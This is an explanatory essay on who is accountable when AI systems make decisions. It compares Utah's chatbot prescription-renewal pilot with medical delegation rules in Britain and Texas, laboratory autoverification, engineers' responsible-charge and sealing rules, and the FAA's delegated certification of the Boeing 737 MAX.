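# Which decisions AI systems may make without a named accountable human

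## Decisions, delegation and who answers for them

Accountability for automated decisions concerns who must explain, correct and bear the consequences of a decision that a computer system made or helped to make. Professions and public bodies have long had rules on when a person, or a written rule, may act for someone else, and on who answers for the result. Doctors, for example, sign prescriptions that receptionists have typed, and engineers put their seals on drawings by junior staff. AI systems now do some of the same work, and regulators have begun to work out how far the old rules apply to them.

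In Utah, a company called Doctronic runs a website where a chatbot renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, under an agreement in which the state suspends some of its licensing rules. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the software finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal when AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) appeared in July. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, provides for a later phase in which doctors review a sample of renewals afterwards.

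Suppose that phase has arrived, and a patient asks for more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the approved list. The system cannot measure blood pressure, as the pharmacy professor David Nau points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). The patient's blood pressure has fallen too low, but the chat does not reveal this, and the system renews the prescription. A week later the patient faints and falls on a staircase. No physician saw the request, so who is accountable for the fall?

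The company, the company physician whose name is on the prescription, the pharmacist who dispensed the pills, and the officials who suspended the rules could each be held accountable for the renewal. The patient's own doctor wrote the original prescription but, by Nau's account, would not know about the renewal unless they looked for it.

### Decisions, recommendations and delegation

A decision determines what happens to someone unless a person steps in to stop it, while a recommendation leaves the decision to someone else. British medicine uses a signature to distinguish the two. The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors and physician associates, who are clinicians but not doctors. Its *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* says that an associate may propose a prescription-only medicine, but that among the people the GMC regulates,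 only a doctor may sign for it. The associate and the doctor are each responsible for their own part.

Software output is **decision support** when a person weighs it with other information before deciding. A decision is **solely automated** when no person was meaningfully involved in it. In the opening phase of the pilot, the program only proposed the lisinopril renewal. In the late phase, the same program produces the same output, but the renewal is solely automated.

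Renewing prescriptions involves a decision because, even if most renewals are routine, somebody or something has to identify the ones that are not. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's own page on the pilot, calls renewals administrative work and refers to "safely delegating these repetitive tasks to AI". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The board has the better argument, and the company partly concedes the point in its proposal to the state, which describes an eight-part assessment meant to mirror a physician's clinical decision-making.

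The GMC's *Delegation and referral* defines delegation as asking a colleague to take responsibility for care or treatment on one's behalf, and it splits accountability between the doctor and the colleague. The doctor is accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, and the steps taken to keep the patient safe. A doctor who has done all this properly is not accountable for what the colleague then does or fails to do. The colleague must understand the task, be capable of it, and seek help when it looks unsafe to go on.

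Software can imitate one part of this. Developers can program it for **escalation**, which means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. The Utah agreement requires escalation for cases that are complex, fall outside the guidelines or raise safety concerns. But software cannot take responsibility. If a doctor treats it as a colleague, and so disclaims whatever it does after a careful handover, no one holds the share of accountability that a human colleague would have had. Philosophers call the worst outcome a **responsibility gap**, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

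### Cause, answerability, liability and discipline

Someone who asks who was responsible for the fall may mean any of four things, and the answers can name different people.

They may be asking what caused it. The software, the company's choice of questions and the pharmacist's decision to dispense all contributed, but a list of causes does not tell anyone whom to ask for an explanation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recognised this problem in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit. One is "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to an outcome that responsibility is hard to attribute to any of them. Another is the computer as scapegoat, where people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor. "The system approved it" may be a true statement about cause, but it does not identify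 who is accountable.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, his term for whoever is entitled to an account. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a court, a regulator or a hospital's complaints panel. An **accountable person** is therefore a named individual who must explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences if it was made badly. The duty to correct a decision goes slightly beyond Bovens's definition, but it matters in the lisinopril case because the next patient with low blood pressure will use the same chatbot.

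Legal liability decides who must pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate it with responsibility and so overlook the other parts of responsibility. The remaining two of Nissenbaum's barriers are attempts to avoid blame or payment. Developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable, and firms claim ownership of software without liability for it. Utah has not let Doctronic avoid liability this way. Under the agreement, an injured patient keeps every legal remedy against the company, and according to Nau the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the system causes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance covering the AI. These arrangements help the patient on the staircase get compensation, but they don't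 guarantee an explanation, because an insurer can settle a claim without anyone finding out why the chat missed the low pressure.

Professional discipline depends on a licence, because a regulator that finds a practitioner fell below the standard of the profession can restrict or end their right to practise. Discipline can apply even to people who never see a patient. Under the GMC's *Leadership and management*, for example, a doctor on a hospital's board remains accountable to the regulator for their own conduct there. A regulator cannot discipline software this way because software has no licence.

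One Utah document protects some clinicians from professional discipline but still lets patients sue. In it, the state's licensing division promises to take no action for unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a company clinician whose only role in a prescription renewal is to be its named prescriber. A clinician who has direct contact with patients or other providers loses this protection. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Utah's three newer health pilots follow a similar pattern, in which the state holds back its own enforcement but the agreements do not shield the company or its clinicians from liability.

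The MDU's *Prescribing*, advice from a body that British doctors consult about prescribing errors, says they are responsible for every prescription they sign, including those that non-clinical staff produced. The name on a British prescription therefore identifies someone who vouches for it. In the late phase of the Utah pilot, the name may be that of a physician who never saw the request, whom the licensing division has agreed not to act against, and who might or might not lose in court. That physician is named but only partly meets the definition of an accountable person.

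### Three arrangements for sign-off

Organisations that let software into a decision can arrange the human side in three ways.

| Arrangement | Meaning | The lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|---|
| **Case-level sign-off** | A named person approves each individual decision before it takes effect | A physician reads the request and approves it before it reaches the pharmacy |
| **Rule-level sign-off** | A named person approves the rule, protocol or system that then decides many cases without individual approval | A named physician approves the drug list, the questions and the triggers for escalation; the renewal goes out unseen |
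| **Organisation-only accountability** | An organisation answers for the decision, but no individual has their name on the case or the rule | The company answers, and nobody inside it does so by name |

Under rule-level sign-off, a human can answer for a case that no human looked at. If one physician had approved the protocol under their own name, the patient or the regulator could ask that physician after the fall why the chat accepts a lisinopril request without a recent blood-pressure reading. The physician could then add the question or remove the drug from the list, which would benefit every later patient. A colleague who had approved this one renewal among several hundred that week might have far less to say. But a physician who approves a protocol cannot vouch for a particular patient with an unusual history, so rule-level sign-off handles recurring errors well and one-off errors badly.

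The two kinds of sign-off can coexist. British doctors sign each repeat prescription, and the GMC also requires them to be satisfied with the procedure that generates the prescriptions, including who prepares them and how the practice monitors the patient.

Doctronic's late phase is closer to organisation-only accountability than its prescriptions suggest. Each prescription carries a physician's name, which looks like case-level sign-off, but the physician does not approve it beforehand. The company's chief executive and two state officials signed the agreement that set up the pilot, but it makes the company, rather than a named person, "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the system. Nolla Health, an acne service in one of the newer pilots, comes a little nearer to rule-level sign-off. Holland & Knight report that its AI-initiated prescriptions carry the identifier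 of an overseeing prescriber, so that pharmacies and regulators can find that prescriber. The identifier does not show whether the prescriber can explain or change the system.

There is a serious case for holding the organisation accountable rather than a named person. The organisation controls the software and has the money, and when many people are involved it can be unfair to single out one employee. But an organisation chooses who speaks for it, and a licensing board cannot suspend a medical licence that a company never held. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the decision. They are likely to matter less when a renewal is wrongly refused and the patient can see a doctor the same day than when a harmful renewal is approved and nobody notices.

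### Terms for human review

Human review of each case is worth little if it changes nothing. **Meaningful human involvement** is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. A physician with ten seconds per renewal has the authority and probably the competence, but not the time. Reviewers are also prone to **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

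Two measurements help show what human review does. The **override rate** is the share of system outputs that human reviewers change. The **agreement rate** is the share of cases in which the system and a human reviewer reach the same result, and it depends heavily on which results are compared. Doctronic's proposal cites its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the system matched clinicians on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases and on the leading diagnosis in 81%. Neither figure covers renewals. When reviewers see the system's answer first, high agreement is ambiguous because it may result from good software or from reviewers approving answers without checking them.

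Under American engineering law, a licensed engineer who seals a design must have been in **responsible charge** of it, which means having directly controlled and personally supervised the work. Reviewing and approving a finished drawing does not meet that standard.

### The question, and the steps towards an answer

Whether a decision may be made without a person approving each case is a separate question from whether it may be made without any named accountable person. When nobody approves individual cases, a named person can still be accountable for the rule used to decide them. If there is no such person either, only an organisation is accountable.

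When software did only part of a job, such as flagging a drug interaction, a clinician had to finish the work and so signed for it. Nolla's system scores a patient's acne from photographs, picks the drug and, in the later phases, sends the order to the pharmacy itself, so a human signs only where someone chooses to require it.

The rules for doctors and engineers who sign for other people's work supply a standard of comparison. With that in hand, someone who has to place an AI system, whether in medical triage, grading or benefits assessment, can take the matter in this order:

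1. Find where the decision is really made, which may be some way upstream of the person who signs.
2. Check whether the law reserves the decision to a person. If it does, good performance by the software does not lift the restriction.
3. Test whether human review changes outcomes when the system is wrong.
4. Decide whether case-by-case sign-off can go, and on what evidence.
5. Name who answers for the decisions that remain automated, and record what that person has the power to change.

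## What clinicians must do before signing for delegated work

Most of medicine's rules on delegation cover what must happen before the delegate starts. For example, a GP who wants a practice nurse to take over blood-pressure reviews for patients on lisinopril must first meet several conditions under GMC guidance in force since 30 January 2024.

### Competence, instructions, supervision and help

The GP must be confident that the nurse has the knowledge, skills and training for the reviews, or that someone will supervise the nurse closely enough to keep patients safe. The GP does not have to set an exam, because universities and regulators have already done much of the checking. The GMC usually expects doctors to delegate to people on a statutory professional register, and it accepts a colleague's role, grade and training as further reassurance. If the colleague is not on a statutory register,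 being on an accredited voluntary one gives some assurance.

The GP must then give instructions that cover what needs doing, by whom and by when. The GP should also check that the nurse understands what they are taking on and when to call in someone more experienced. For these reviews, they might agree on a reading below which the nurse phones the GP instead of booking the next appointment.

Supervision and access to help continue after the handover. The GP must make sure the nurse knows where to find support, and must respond constructively when the nurse raises a concern, because a nurse who expects to be scolded will be slower to ask for help.

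The nurse has duties too, such as knowing enough about the patient, which may mean reading the notes and test results. A doctor or physician associate in the nurse's place would also have to put the patient's safety ahead of their own training or performance assessment. The GMC's duty to seek help applies even after someone has agreed to do the task alone, so they can ask a more experienced colleague to take over halfway through.

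NHS Digital applies the same conditions to hospital clinicians who let others accept, reject or redirect incoming referrals through the English health service's booking system. Even when those people follow a standard protocol, the clinician must be satisfied that they are competent and well enough informed, and remains accountable for having delegated. A hospital might well give software the work of sorting referrals by protocol.

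### Who answers when the delegate makes a mistake

Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported a letter in which the GMC's chief executive, Charlie Massey, assured doctors that they are not accountable for what physician associates do if the doctors have delegated properly. But Doctors' Association UK complained in *Patient safety fears despite GMC guidance for supervision of physician associates* (2025) that supervisors still retain responsibility and accountability for the patient's care.

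The association has a point, because the GMC's rule has an exception. The consultant or clinician responsible for a patient remains accountable for that patient's overall management, whoever carries out the individual tasks. A GP who delegated properly is not accountable if the nurse misreads one blood pressure, but may have to explain why no one was following the patient if the nurse records three low readings over six months and nobody changes the dose. The boundary between these two kinds of failure is unclear, and a supervisor could reasonably want more guidance than the GMC has given.

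Under the Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code*, a physician may delegate any medical act that a reasonable and prudent physician would consider sound to delegate. The delegate must be qualified, properly trained and supervised, and must not claim to be authorised to practise medicine. But the physician "remains responsible for the medical acts" of the delegate, which is close to the opposite of the GMC's rule.

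The same chapter then softens this by providing that a physician is not liable for what a nurse practitioner or physician assistant does solely because the physician signed the order or protocol authorising it, unless the physician had reason to think the delegate incompetent. The two provisions are compatible if responsibility and liability are separate. The signature alone does not make the physician liable, but the physician cannot disclaim responsibility for the nurse's work before the medical board. An older board rule, Texas Medical Board's *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 193.5* (2013), made this explicit by keeping physicians responsible to the board and to their patients despite the protection from liability. The board has since repealed that chapter, as the malpractice insurer TMLT noted in *Revised TMB rules now in effect* (2025), but the sentence in the statute remains in force.

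Texas is also much more specific than the GMC about supervising delegated prescribing. The physician and the delegate sign a written agreement that lists the types of drug the delegate may or may not prescribe and includes plans for consultation and emergencies. They must meet at least once a month, keep a record of each meeting, and review and re-sign the agreement every year. In most settings a physician can have such agreements with no more than seven full-time delegates. Each must tell the other about any past disciplinary action before signing, and must tell the other at once if a licensing board later investigates them. The medical board publishes a searchable list of who delegates to whom.

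The chart review requirement is weak. The agreement must provide for review, but the Texas Legislature let the two people signing it decide how many charts to include, so a physician could comply by reading very few.

Texas law also sets different limits on how much judgement a physician may delegate. Protocols for nurse practitioners and physician assistants are supposed to leave room for professional judgement and need not describe every step. A protocol for a pharmacist cannot delegate diagnosis. In public health programmes, a standing order lets staff treat people for a specified disease but cannot cover anything that requires independent medical judgement. Under the repealed rules, a physician who signed a standing order delegating such judgement could lose their licence.

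In Texas, a delegate's freedom depends largely on their own training and licence. Software has no licence, so if Texas extended the same pattern to it, software could carry out steps but not make judgments. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's objection to Doctronic was similar. For now the Texas chapter does not cover software, since it permits delegation only to a "person". A physician who let a chatbot prescribe also could not rely on the protection from liability, which covers only the acts of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

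### Patient group directions

A British nurse can give a patient a prescription-only medicine without a prescription under a patient group direction, a written instruction to supply or administer a particular medicine to anyone who fits a description. NHS England (2020) stresses that this is not a form of prescribing. No prescriber considers the individual patient, because the people who signed the direction have authorised the supply in advance. British law regulates this rule-level sign-off in detail.

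The UK government's guidance, *Patient group directions*, calls for each direction to be signed by a doctor or dentist, a pharmacist, the other members of the group that developed it, and the clinical governance lead of the organisation that authorises it. Every professional who will work under the direction signs as well. Under *Recommendations*, from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service, the doctor and pharmacist vouch that the clinical and pharmaceutical content is accurate and rests on the best available evidence, so it is clear whom to ask if the direction contains the wrong dose. The person who signs for the organisation vouches that it followed its own procedures and met the legal requirements.

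NICE assigns the drafting of the direction to a named lead author, so the doctor who signs it need not have written it. An engineer could not seal a drawing under the same arrangement.

The law sets some of the limits. A schedule to *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* lists seventeen particulars that a patient group direction must contain, including the clinical criteria for treatment, any excluded groups, the maximum dose, and when staff should seek a doctor's advice. It also lists the professions that may use a direction, so NHS England had to consult on changing the regulations when it considered adding biomedical scientists. According to NICE's *Patient group directions*, only registered members of the listed professions whom the organisation has authorised by name may use the direction.

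NICE further limits patient group directions. It says most patients should get their medicines through individual decisions, with directions reserved for limited situations where they help patients without making care less safe. Staff should not use them for drugs that need frequent dose changes or complex monitoring, when the diagnosis is uncertain, or to manage long-term conditions such as hypertension. A British nurse should therefore not renew lisinopril for high blood pressure under a patient group direction, although Utah's pilot gives that task to a chatbot.

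Texas has a closely related arrangement, the standing delegation order, which lets staff act before a physician has examined the patient. When the Texas Medical Board proposed its current chapter on delegation, it listed mostly drugs for which an examination adds little, such as oral contraceptives, pinworm treatments and vaccines, for use under these orders. The proposal required the physician to sign the order and to review it every year.

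Validation of a patient group direction consists of a review of the evidence, followed by a registered professional's check on each patient. Nobody tests the direction on a batch of trial patients before it takes effect. The professional must establish that the patient meets the criteria and that no exclusion applies, consider the patient's circumstances and preferences, and refer the patient elsewhere if necessary. They may not delegate this responsibility. The doctor signs only the direction, while the professional records how each patient met the criteria and signs that record.

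The organisation must also give each direction an end date, no more than three years after authorisation, and staff must stop using the direction after that date unless someone renews it. The organisation must have a process for reviewing a direction early, for instance when there is new information about the drug's safety or the law changes. An expiry date is a sensible default because it requires those who want to keep a direction to renew it, when it could otherwise run for years without anyone reading it.

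### Laboratory autoverification

Hospital laboratories let software release test results that no member of staff has looked at, a practice called autoverification. For example, after an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, a program checks the figure against a set of rules. If the figure passes, the program sends it straight to the doctor who ordered the test. Otherwise, the program holds it for a technician.

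Siemens Healthineers, which makes laboratory equipment, explains the requirements in training material based on the 2009 checklist of the College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories. The laboratory had to document that it had validated the process before use and tested it at least once a year afterwards. The rules had to include every check that staff had been making by hand, and could add others.

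The limits work mainly by holding results back. The program could not release a result if the test had failed quality control or the analyser had flagged a problem. It also had to screen for values that were medically improbable or outside the range the laboratory can report. If a laboratory used delta checks, which compare a result with the same patient's earlier ones, the rules were to include them too. Each automatically released result was labelled as such, so an auditor can find the results that nobody saw.

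Laboratories also had to be able to switch the rules off. Under the written procedure at FHS, an American hospital group, the department manager tells staff when to suspend autoverification, and it stays off until the manager or the laboratory director allows it back on. A technician must confirm that the suspension has worked by going through individual samples and recording whether the system still released each one automatically. The accompanying form, FHS's *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Validation Form* (2003), has spaces for the times off and on, the technician's name, and whether the fault lay in the test method, the instrument or the software.

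The international standard for medical laboratories (ISO, 2022) adds requirements on approving documents and correcting errors. Authorised people with the relevant expertise must approve each document before the laboratory issues it. The standard counts procedures and software documentation as documents, so this would cover written release rules. When something goes wrong, the laboratory must deal with the consequences for patients, find the cause, and determine whether similar errors exist elsewhere. This last duty matters a great deal for automated rules, because a faulty rule may have released hundreds of wrong results before anyone noticed, whereas a technician who misjudges one potassium result has probably made only that mistake.

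### How far software resembles a delegate

A human delegate can refuse a task, and a regulator can discipline a delegate who does it badly. The GMC's division of accountability depends on both facts, because it relieves the doctor only of the share that a colleague has taken on. Software can't refuse a task or be disciplined, so it seems poorly suited to delegated work.

But laboratories rely on autoverification rules, which cannot refuse or face discipline either. This is a counterexample to the general claim that only someone with a licence may act without case-by-case approval. How much more the example shows depends on the safeguards laboratories use in place of a delegate's conscience and licence.

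Instead of refusing, laboratory systems hold a suspect result. This works for potassium because its plausible range is known, and because a bad sample often triggers an instrument flag or shows a sudden jump from last week's value. In the lisinopril case, the chatbot had no reading to check. A nurse might have noticed that the patient was unsteady and declined to go on, even if no protocol mentioned it. Developers can train a model to escalate when it is unsure, which may catch some cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but the approver then has to show by testing that the model escalates at the right moments. This is easier for a laboratory, which can read its rules line by line and run a sample through each.

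The doctor who ordered a laboratory test is a second safeguard. If the software's rules miss an odd potassium result, it still reaches that doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to do, so the software releases information without choosing a treatment. When a chatbot renews a prescription, the next person to see it is a pharmacist, who may have little more information about the patient than the chatbot had.

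Discipline removes unsafe practitioners and gives the others a reason to be careful. Withdrawing an unsafe AI program removes it from practice, arguably better than a licensing board can remove a person, because one decision stops every copy at once. But only people can be deterred by discipline, so it has to fall on whoever approved the program and can withdraw it. The Texas disclosure rules suggest one way to help these people. Suppliers could be required to tell a hospital about past incidents and open investigations before it signs, and about new ones as soon as they arise.

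British doctors might prefer to treat sending a patient to an AI service as a referral. The GMC's guidance mentions colleagues and services but not software, and it lets a doctor refer a patient to an unregulated service if the doctor is confident that systems exist to verify the safety and quality of its care. Referral suits an AI clinic better than delegation does, because the doctor needs evidence about the service rather than about a colleague's training. But a doctor who refers properly is not accountable for what the service then does. If the service is a company running a chatbot, and no clinician there has signed the protocol, only the company is accountable for the patient's care after the referral.

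## What engineers must do before sealing or certifying work

A licensed American engineer takes professional responsibility for a set of plans by marking it with a seal, which may be a stamp or a digital mark. Engineers cannot hand off accountability for a design they will seal, whereas a British doctor can refer a patient to another service without being accountable for what that service then does. State rules limit what an engineer may seal, and the main condition is that the engineer has responsible charge of the work.

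### Why checking finished drawings is not enough

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer in responsible charge to take an active part in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the people who make them, so just reviewing the finished drawings is not enough.

Suppose a junior engineer designs the floor of a school library, and a senior engineer first sees the drawings on the day they are due. The senior engineer can check that the beams will hold the load written on the drawings. But the drawings don't show that the junior engineer never asked whether the school wants rolling shelves, which weigh far more than ordinary ones. An engineer who had set the design loads at the start would probably have asked.

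A careful late review could still catch more mistakes than lax supervision from the start. But a licensing board can't easily tell afterwards how closely an engineer checked a finished drawing, while one who took part in the design will usually have left marked-up drafts, emails and calculations.

### The North Carolina rule

Rule 56.0701 of the North Carolina Administrative Code forbids engineers to seal any plan unless they were in responsible charge of the work "through direct control and personal supervision". They need full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and the rule breaks this down into four duties:

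1. They must have the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both in progress and at the end, and they must use it. A senior engineer who could have ordered a deeper beam but never looked at a draft would fail.
2. They must be personally aware of the scope of the work, its needs, its limitations and any special requirements, such as the rolling shelves.
3. They must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they understand the work.
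4. They must accept full responsibility for it.

The engineer has to prove all this and keep the records, calculations and drawings needed to do so. Two or more professionals can share a drawing if they note under the seal which subject each is responsible for.

In North Carolina, *21 N.C. Admin. Code 56.1101* separately makes it misconduct to seal the work of "another individual" without responsible charge. Even if software is not an "individual", rule 56.0701 still applies, because it covers any plan, whether a person or software drew it.

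Since May 2024, North Carolina engineers have been able to exercise responsible charge over subcontractors and other outsiders, not just their own employees (Tripp, 2024, *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*). Tripp, the state licensing board's lawyer, argues that the change also adds to engineers' duties, because they can no longer satisfy the rule by employing people and barely supervising them.

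He also reprints a ten-question test by a former board member, Stacey Smith. Some of the questions apply easily to software, such as whether the engineer can require changes and whether they spent enough time during the work to understand its details. It is harder to answer yes to whether the engineer trained the people doing the work and knows their capabilities and methods. A senior engineer who has worked with a junior for three years knows which mistakes to look for, but knows much less about an AI design tool bought last month. The supplier may also replace the tool's model without much notice.

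The board often learns of a problem because someone complains. In the presentation *Rules of Professional Conduct*, Evans (2026), a senior member of the board's staff, counts 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and says that members of the public brought 47% of the engineering cases. He also describes a national rise in forged seals, often by freelancers who put real engineers' licence numbers on their own work. A seal is therefore only a claim that a particular engineer controlled the design, and years may pass before anyone checks that claim.

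### Engineering bodies' guidance on AI

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved in July 2025, applies the responsible-charge rule to AI and adds further requirements. Engineers must oversee all the data that goes into the tool and use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete. They should keep records of the inputs and outputs, their assessment of the tool and how they validated the results. They should use AI only for work in which they are already competent. The most demanding provision requires them to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

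Texas asks less of engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. It tells engineers to review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, but does not mention reproducing it. The board concluded that its existing rules were adequate.

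NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, takes a position between the two. Its members adopted a statement on AI (NCEES, 2025), which the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent to its licensees in January 2026. In the text attached to the board's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), NCEES asks engineers to check AI output independently before they use it. It also says that results should be verifiable, with methods, data sources and assumptions clearly documented. The board noted that the statement is not part of Idaho law.

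NCEES also maintains model laws and rules for the states. Its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), prepared for its August meeting, lists no motions that mention AI or responsible charge. The closest are two proposals to update the definitions of seals and digital signatures, and the committee behind them concedes that they will not stop sealing fraud. NSPE's position may still develop, because its working group is still gathering views from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers, according to *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), the notice for an October webinar.

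### An engineer who checked the report but not the design

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes rulings on hypothetical cases. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, case 24-2, concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, as well as plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer uses AI to draft both, then checks the report's key facts against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client later finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

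The ethics board did not object to the use of AI itself. It found that the engineer had kept the report under their direction and control, much as if they had checked an intern's draft. But it also found that the engineer had acted unethically by uploading the client's information without permission and leaving out technical citations. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It said that an engineer should give an AI tool guidelines and constraints at the start, as they would an intern, and then challenge its recommendations until they understand the result. The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, although the board favoured disclosure when AI plays a substantial part.

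The finding on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, because the engineer did most of their checking after the software had written the draft. Their earlier involvement probably explains the finding, since they had monitored the site for over a year and had chosen the material that went into the tool. The ruling does not settle whether a thorough review would have made the plans acceptable, but under the definition a review alone would not have been enough.

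The ethics board had treated earlier software similarly. In case 90-6 it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they had prepared them or directed the engineers who did. In case 98-3 it condemned an engineer who bought a design program on CD-ROM and began offering services in a field where they had no experience. The engineer in the AI case was competent, which suggests that a rule about competence would not have prevented the mistake.

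### Can an engineer reproduce what the software did?

North Carolina's reproduction rule is hard to apply literally, because engineers already rely on calculations that nobody could repeat by hand. To analyse the library floor, a structural program divides the frame into small elements and solves the equation *Ku = f*, where *K* describes the stiffness of the elements and their connections, *u* lists the unknown movements, and *f* lists the loads. Solving for *n* unknowns by plain elimination takes about *n*³/3 multiplications, or roughly 330 billion for a model with 10,000 unknowns. A person doing one every ten seconds would need about 100,000 years. Programs use shortcuts that greatly reduce the work, but it is still too much for an engineer to do on paper.

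On a natural reading, an engineer who lets an AI tool choose the beam sizes could satisfy the North Carolina board's rule by running the frame through a conventional structural program, since the board does not require hand calculation. But the engineer can't repeat that program's arithmetic either, so being able to repeat a calculation can't be the main thing that makes it safe to rely on.

A defender of the rule could answer that conventional programs use published methods, give the same answer to the same input, and can be tested on problems with known solutions, while a generative AI tool may produce a different floor layout each time. This difference is real, but it creates another problem for the rule. Many layouts would be acceptable, so a competent engineer working alone would probably arrive at a different one, and it is unclear whether that counts as reproducing the output. A sensible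 reading is that the engineer must be able to justify the layout without relying on the tool.

Simplified checks can provide some of that justification. Suppose one beam in the library spans 10 metres, is simply supported at each end and carries 12 kilonewtons per metre. Its greatest bending moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span, which gives 150 kilonewton-metres. If the software reports 15, someone has probably misplaced a decimal point or entered the wrong units. The check takes a minute, but it will not reveal a badly designed connection or a hole cut through the beam in the wrong place.

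Building a second, independent model can reveal more errors. Another engineer builds it from the drawings and site data, preferably in different software, without copying the first model's input file. If the two models disagree, the engineers have to find out why. Agreement doesn't rule out a mistake, because both models will be wrong if both engineers took the floor load from a brief that left out the rolling shelves. Two AI tools trained on similar material could also share a mistake, so using one to check the other may add little.

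These checks protect people in the library better than an engineer's general ability to reproduce the output, because they test the particular design. The engineer in case 24-2 could presumably have drawn competent plans unaided, but still failed to notice the missing safety features. The reproduction rule helps exclude engineers who could not do the work without the tool, but North Carolina's competence rule already excludes them. The NCEES wording is therefore the better standard, because it includes independent checks and verifiable results. It would also stop an engineer from sealing an AI prediction that no other method could confirm.

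### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

In American aviation, the person who certifies a design often works for the company that wants to sell it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new airliner meets its safety regulations, but federal law lets it delegate much of this work. Under its organisation designation programme, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to have a unit of its own employees make some of these findings for the agency. The manufacturer must give them enough authority to do this work and protect them from conflicting duties and interference.

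There are good reasons for this arrangement. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft in detail and can follow the design from the start, as responsible charge would require. The FAA would need far more specialists to do all the work itself. But the engineers' pay and promotion depend on the company whose work they are judging.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey cited by the US House transportation committee in 2020, more than a third of respondents in this role said they had perceived such pressure.

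The inquiries also found that important information had not reached the people who needed it. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS so that it could operate at lower speeds and move the tail surface much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that key FAA certification engineers said they had not known about this change. In one simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the results catastrophic. The House committee found that some Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of this test but did not tell the FAA.

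Even with more independence, those FAA engineers would not have known about the change, and the Boeing employees who knew about the simulator test needed independence as well as information. A signatory therefore needs both. An AI company's employee who approved its product for use in a hospital could face the same two problems. They might fear for their job, or they might have approved a narrow version that colleagues later expanded without telling them.

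Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who perform delegated work and by introducing penalties for interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

Engineers who seal buildings usually have employers too, but in North Carolina their duty extends beyond the firm. If someone overrules their judgement and this endangers the public, they must inform the employer, the client, other affected parties and any appropriate regulatory agency. An engineer who stays silent risks losing their licence, so they have a reason to speak up even if their employer objects. Many states exempt manufacturers' engineers from licensing, so an aircraft engineer may not have a licence to lose.

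### The seal and the medical protocol

Unlike a doctor who signs a patient group direction, the engineer who seals the library floor must have been involved in that particular design throughout. This is partly because nurses may use the same direction for thousands of patients, while engineers usually design a building once. The organisation can also withdraw a faulty direction before the next patient arrives, but children may already be standing on a faulty floor when someone discovers the fault.

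For ordinary design work, an engineer can't approve a general method once and then let others seal whatever it produces. Engineers do reuse some designs, but North Carolina's responsible-charge rule leaves the adaptation of a standard design plan to a new site to a separate rule.

If this standard applied to every decision an AI system made, it would rule out most automation, because nobody could take part in thousands of prescription renewals from start to finish. But someone could be in responsible charge of the system itself. NSPE has moved some way towards this idea. NSPE (2023) wanted people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure, and the society's position now also covers people who deploy them.

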